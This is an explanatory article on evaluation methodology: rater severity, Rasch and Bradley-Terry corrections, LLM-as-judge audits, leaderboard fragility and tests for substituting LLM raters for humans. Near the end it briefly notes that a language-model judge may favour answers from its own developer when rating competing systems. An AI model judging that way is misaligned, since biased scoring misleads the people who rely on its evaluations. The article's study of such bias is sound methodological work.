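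| Many-facet Rasch model | Both human-feedback models, T5, supervised |

After correction, the two human-feedback models also ranked above the human-written summaries. The smaller one has only 1.3 billion parameters. A developer who trusted the raw averages would have chosen T5.

The second model has no rater terms, so correcting for raters did not cause the swap between the first and second rows. Rasch-type models stretch the ends of the scale, which can reorder systems when many scores are close to the maximum, as they were here.

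The larger change in the third row is surprising, because most raters reportedly scored all 19 summaries of an article, which should leave little bias to remove. But the published counts, 6,312 ratings of 639 articles, average only about ten ratings per article, so many sets may have been incomplete. A table of each rater's share of each system's ratings would show whether the imbalance was large enough to matter.

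A more serious problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each system. Each fit then has its own free constant, as unlinked groups of raters do. Suppose the fit for system A gives an average quality of 2 and an average severity of 1. A quality of 1 and a severity of 0 would fit A's scores equally well. If system B has a quality of 1.5 and a severity of 0, A is half a logit ahead of B under the first pair of estimates and half a logit behind under the second.

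The scores can be compared only if all 19 fits share a zero point, and the paper does not report how the fits were anchored. It attributes the rise of the larger human-feedback model to the raters, who looked severe in that system's fit, but a shifted zero point would produce the same pattern. If the raters really were severe, they should look equally severe on the other systems, but their severity estimates varied noticeably across systems.

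Separate fits also discard most of the links between raters. In a fit for one system, two raters are linked only if both scored the same summary. There were 371 such summaries across the 19 systems, or about 20 per system. Connecting 15 raters takes at least 14, and more if some of them link raters who are already connected.

Fitting all the summaries together, with one severity per rater, would put the systems on a common scale. The version with an added term for each system could not be estimated, but that term is unnecessary because the model already estimates each summary's quality, and an analyst can average those estimates by system. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. The results show that the ranking of systems depends on the analysis, but they don't establish that rater effects had hidden the best systems.

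### A pre-registered test

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of language models that score essays, tested for changes in ranking under stricter conditions. Its author registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. Twelve language models each scored the same 977 Portuguese essays three times. On the scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below, a spread of 219 points.

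This ranking ordered the raters, not the systems whose work they had rated, by how well they agreed with human scores. The measure of agreement was quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and so partly penalises constant severity. Correcting a harsh rater could therefore raise its rank.

The test estimated each rater's offsets from a random half of the essays, subtracted them from that rater's scores on the other half, and ranked the raters on that second half with and without the correction. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of raters changed order, and the largest reversal was 0.029 on the kappa scale. Corrections with shuffled labels gave a threshold of 0.107 for the largest reversal among all 66 pairs, so none of the 16 reversals could be distinguished from chance.

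The test could detect only reversals above about 0.11, while the best and worst raters differed by 0.20 on the full data. It gives no evidence that severity changes which rater looks best, but it doesn't rule out modest effects. It also doesn't show whether correction would reorder systems that different raters had scored unequally.

Severity mattered much more when a decision depended on a fixed score. With a pass mark of 600, one severe rater failed 56% of all essays even though the human scores had passed them. Subtracting an offset estimated from 100 anchor essays cut this to 10%, but the corrected rater also passed 16% that should have failed. The same can happen when a project releases a system only if its average score reaches a minimum.

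### When the rater is updated

Replacing a language-model rater with a newer version can create the problem of unequal shares that the formula describes. In the essay audit, severity shifted by more than chance would explain in all five comparisons between versions.

| Older version | Newer version | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
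| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a team scores one system with only Sonnet 4.5 and a later system with only Sonnet 4.6, the entire 133-point difference between the two versions counts against the later system.

Scoring the same anchor essays with both versions reveals the shift. In resampling tests, 20 anchor essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest shift needed about 100. On average, calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false decline between the two Sonnet versions, but an error of about 7 points remained in any one deployment. Rescoring the old system's answers with the new rater avoids comparing scores from different rater versions.

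### Assignment and the stability of a ranking

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) had already measured how much the assignment of raters affects rankings of machine translation systems. The researchers used professional translators' judgements of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three raters had marked the errors in every translation, and a formula turned the errors into scores. The researchers could therefore simulate many smaller studies by choosing which of the three ratings to use.

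Stable ranking probability measures stability by comparing pairs of simulated studies with the same design. A pair counts as a success if every significant difference between systems in one study has the same direction in the other. The stable ranking probability is the success rate over all pairs.

They compared three ways of assigning the work:

- **No grouping:** raters may receive more translations from some systems than from others.
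- **Balanced by system:** each rater scores one translation from every system, but the source documents may differ.
- **Grouped by document:** each rater scores every system's translation of the same document.

Grouping by document roughly doubled stability in the English–German data compared with no grouping. Balancing by system also improved stability substantially, though usually by less. Under either plan, each rater scores the same share of every system's output, which removes the bias from constant severity. Grouping by document also cancels a rater's reaction to a particular text, such as a strict view of how legal documents should sound.

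Riley and colleagues then tested whether z-scores could repair a poor assignment. Z-scores helped most when one rater did much more work than others or when translations were not grouped. In the English–Chinese data, they could make up for the lack of grouping. The gain was usually modest when assignments were balanced and grouped. This is what the formula predicts, because subtracting a rater's mean does not change a comparison when that rater scored every system equally often.

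For a fixed budget, one rating on each of many documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many. Suppose one system's lead over another varies between documents with variance $d^2$, and the noise in a single comparison has variance $s^2$. With *N* documents and *K* ratings of each, the variance of the average lead is

$$\frac{d^2 + s^2/K}{N} = \frac{Kd^2 + s^2}{NK}$$

If the budget $NK$ is fixed, a larger *K* only increases the variance. This applies when the aim is to compare average scores.

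A ranking can also be stable but inaccurate if the same bias recurs every time, as Riley and colleagues acknowledge. They worked only with expert raters, and their results on whether raters should do equal amounts of work were opposite for the two languages.

### Testing whether a gap is real

A significance test can mistake a few raters' habits for a reliable difference between systems. Suppose ten people rate system A and ten others rate system B, with 100 ratings each. Severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 and noise has a standard deviation of 1. If we treat the 2,000 ratings as independent and ignore differences between items, the gap between the systems has a standard error of 0.05. But each person's 100 ratings share one severity, and the correct standard error is

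$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.25}{10} + \frac{1}{1000}\right)} = 0.23$$

A gap of 0.2 points looks like four standard errors in the first calculation and is less than one in the second.

The bootstrap can account for this if it resamples raters and items rather than individual labels. The analyst draws raters and items at random with replacement, recalculates the gap from the labels those raters gave those items, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the gap varies. If the scores are corrected, the analyst should also refit the rater model each time, because the offsets are estimates too.

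Pandita and colleagues tested how the way raters are assigned to items affects a comparison between two models. They simulated one model whose answers followed the human labels and another with 30% of its answers randomly altered. They then compared the models' accuracy using 5,000 labels from DICES 350, which has a crossed design. The p-value was 0.019 when they drew new raters for each item and 0.045 when they drew one set of raters for all items.

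Both values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the two methods disagreed on a harder comparison, in which only 20% of the answers were altered. The method that ignored raters' identities found a significant difference in accuracy with 25,000 labels. The method that kept each rater's labels together found none at any number of labels tested, up to 50,000.

Raters had labelled the social media comments in batches of 20, and accounting for those batches increased the number of labels needed. With 30% of answers altered, 500 labels were enough to find a difference in accuracy when the analysis ignored the batches, but 2,500 were needed when it resampled batches and kept the same raters across each batch's items. The researchers tried only a few label counts, with none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be well below fivefold. On some other measures, the number of labels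 needed only doubled.

Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, which seems to contradict the translation results, but the best number depended on what they measured. Comparing how well two models match the spread of human opinion on DICES took about 100 labels per item, because a few labels give little information about how opinion is divided. Comparing accuracy on the social media comments took only one label per item.

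### Rankings built from anonymous votes

Public leaderboards often rank chatbots by visitors' choices between two answers. A voter's severity cancels out because it applies to both answers, and careless votes usually shrink a lead without reversing it. If system A wins 60% of careful votes against B and a fifth of all votes are random, A still wins 58% overall.

Careless votes can change how systems rank when some systems receive more of them than others. Suppose A wins 70% of careful votes against a common rival and B wins 68%. If 30% of the votes on A are random and none of those on B are, A's rate falls to 64% and B appears stronger. In simulations by Katoch and colleagues, simple averages also did worst relative to a corrected model when the schedule of comparisons was unbalanced.

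Correcting such votes requires knowing who cast them. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate a discrimination value for each voter together with the systems' scores, using the same formula as the judge-aware ranking framework. They leave out voters who cast too few votes, then warn or exclude those with low or negative values. This filter can remove people with unusual tastes as well as careless ones.

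Outside researchers cannot apply this method to data without voter identifiers. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 language models from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The public data do not identify voters, and one person may have cast many of the votes. An older release did include identifiers, which let researchers study voters' rising standards.

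The Arena data record the language of each prompt, and the rankings differed considerably between languages. Grok-4 was among the top five overall but last for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic. Some language groups had as few as 50 votes, so part of the variation is noise, but random groups of votes produced much smaller differences between models. If speakers of different languages want different things, or the models serve some languages better than others, separate rankings are more useful than a correction.

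In May 2026, 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on the site. Moondra and colleagues equate this with a 53% chance that the first would beat the fiftieth, but their formula gives 57%. They also call the top 50 statistically indistinguishable, but a small gap alone does not show this. A few hundred direct comparisons could distinguish 57% from 50%.

### When two votes decide the winner

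In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's winner. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two systems, removes the most influential votes and refits the Bradley-Terry model. Refitting confirms every reversal they report, but the method may miss smaller sets that would also change the winner.

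| Data | Removals that changed the leader | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

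Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first. In both votes, it had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without voter identifiers, the researchers could not check whether the people who cast these votes often made unusual choices.

These are worst cases, and removing two random votes would almost never change the winner. The result mainly shows that the top two were practically tied. The leading team in basketball was also easy to displace, even though basketball games have no raters who could be biased.

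The percentages are hard to compare between datasets of different sizes. If two systems are compared 10,000 times, a lead of two standard errors is about 200 votes, and removing 2% of the data can erase it. With 100 comparisons, a lead of two standard errors is about 20 votes, or 20% of the data. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's rankings were harder to overturn because it used expert raters and carefully designed questions, but its small size would also raise the percentage of data that must be removed.

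A ranking this close gives little reason to prefer the winner, with or without correction. Reporting the top systems as tied is more accurate than using a rater model to choose between them.

### Choosing a language model as the rater

Before using a language model to compare systems, a project has to decide whether the model's labels are good enough to replace a person's. High agreement among the human raters doesn't settle this, because it doesn't measure the model. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each human in turn. They set one person's labels aside and test whether the model matches the others about as well as that person does, allowing for the model's lower cost. The test needs at least three people who have all labelled the same 50 to 100 items.

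Sparse data rarely meet that condition. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not, and developed a version that needs at least three labels per item but not the same raters throughout. It works as follows:

1. Draw items at random with replacement, and three human labels for each.
2. Replace one of the three labels with the language model's.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human labels ($R_h$) and for the mixed labels ($R_m$).
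4. Repeat many times. The model passes if $R_m - R_h + 0.1(1 - R_h)$ is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The last term allows a small loss of agreement. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed alpha may fall to 0.56.

In simulations with known true labels, the test accepted fewer than 5% of models that were less accurate than the humans. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of models that were more accurate, and with 200 it accepted 98%. The results hardly changed when each simulated person labelled only a few items.

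On real data, 18 language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when Omar and colleagues chose the best prompting method for each. One image dataset had trusted labels to check these results against. There, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

The test ignores who gave each label, so it can work on anonymous data but may overstate certainty when a few people supplied most of the labels. Omar and colleagues simulated sparse labels and raters with personal biases separately, so their results do not rule out a problem when both occur together.

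A pass also means little when human raters barely agree with each other. In the simulations, random labels began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, and the researchers recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. On the DICES 350 safety data, where agreement is at that limit, four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in each of the 13 demographic groups.

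Constant severity lowers alpha, so a consistent but harsh language model may fail the test even though a correction would make it useful. A project can avoid this by calibrating the model on some anchor items and testing it on others. A model that passes may still favour answers from its own developer when rating competing systems, even if it agrees well with people on most items. The project can check for this by comparing the gap between systems in the model's scores with the gap in human scores of the same answers.

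### When correction can change the choice

Whether correction can change a choice depends on how the systems were rated and on what the decision requires.

| Situation | Can correcting for severity change the choice? |
|---|---|
| Every rater scored the systems equally often, and the highest average wins | No, if each rater's offset is constant |
| Different raters, or different versions of a rater, scored each system | Yes, if the bias is larger than the true gap |
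| A system must reach a fixed score | Yes, but only trusted anchors can show whether the whole pool is harsh |
| Raters favour particular systems | No. The model needs a term for favouritism and raters without the same preference |
| People choose between two answers | No, because severity cancels. Differences in reliability may still matter |

For unequal shares, a quick calculation gives the largest bias that severity could cause. Add up the differences in share for the raters who did more of system A's work than of B's, and call the total *D*. In the worst case, all of this extra work comes from the most lenient rater and replaces work by the harshest, so

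$$|\text{bias}| \le D\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$$

Suppose model A leads by 0.3 points and raters' offsets span 1 point. If *D* is 0.2, the bias is at most 0.2 points, so rater severity alone cannot explain the lead. If *D* is 0.6, the bias could be as large as 0.6 points, which is enough to explain the lead, so estimating the offsets is worthwhile.

The correction must also be precise enough to trust. In the two-system example, it is 0.6 times the estimated difference between the raters. If that difference is 2 points with a standard error of 0.5, the correction is 1.2 points with a standard error of 0.3. This is enough precision to show that most of a raw gap of 1.2 points comes from the raters, but not to determine which system is better if their true qualities differ by 0.1. Having both raters score more of the same answers would reduce the error. If each rater scored equal numbers of answers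 from both systems, no correction would be needed.
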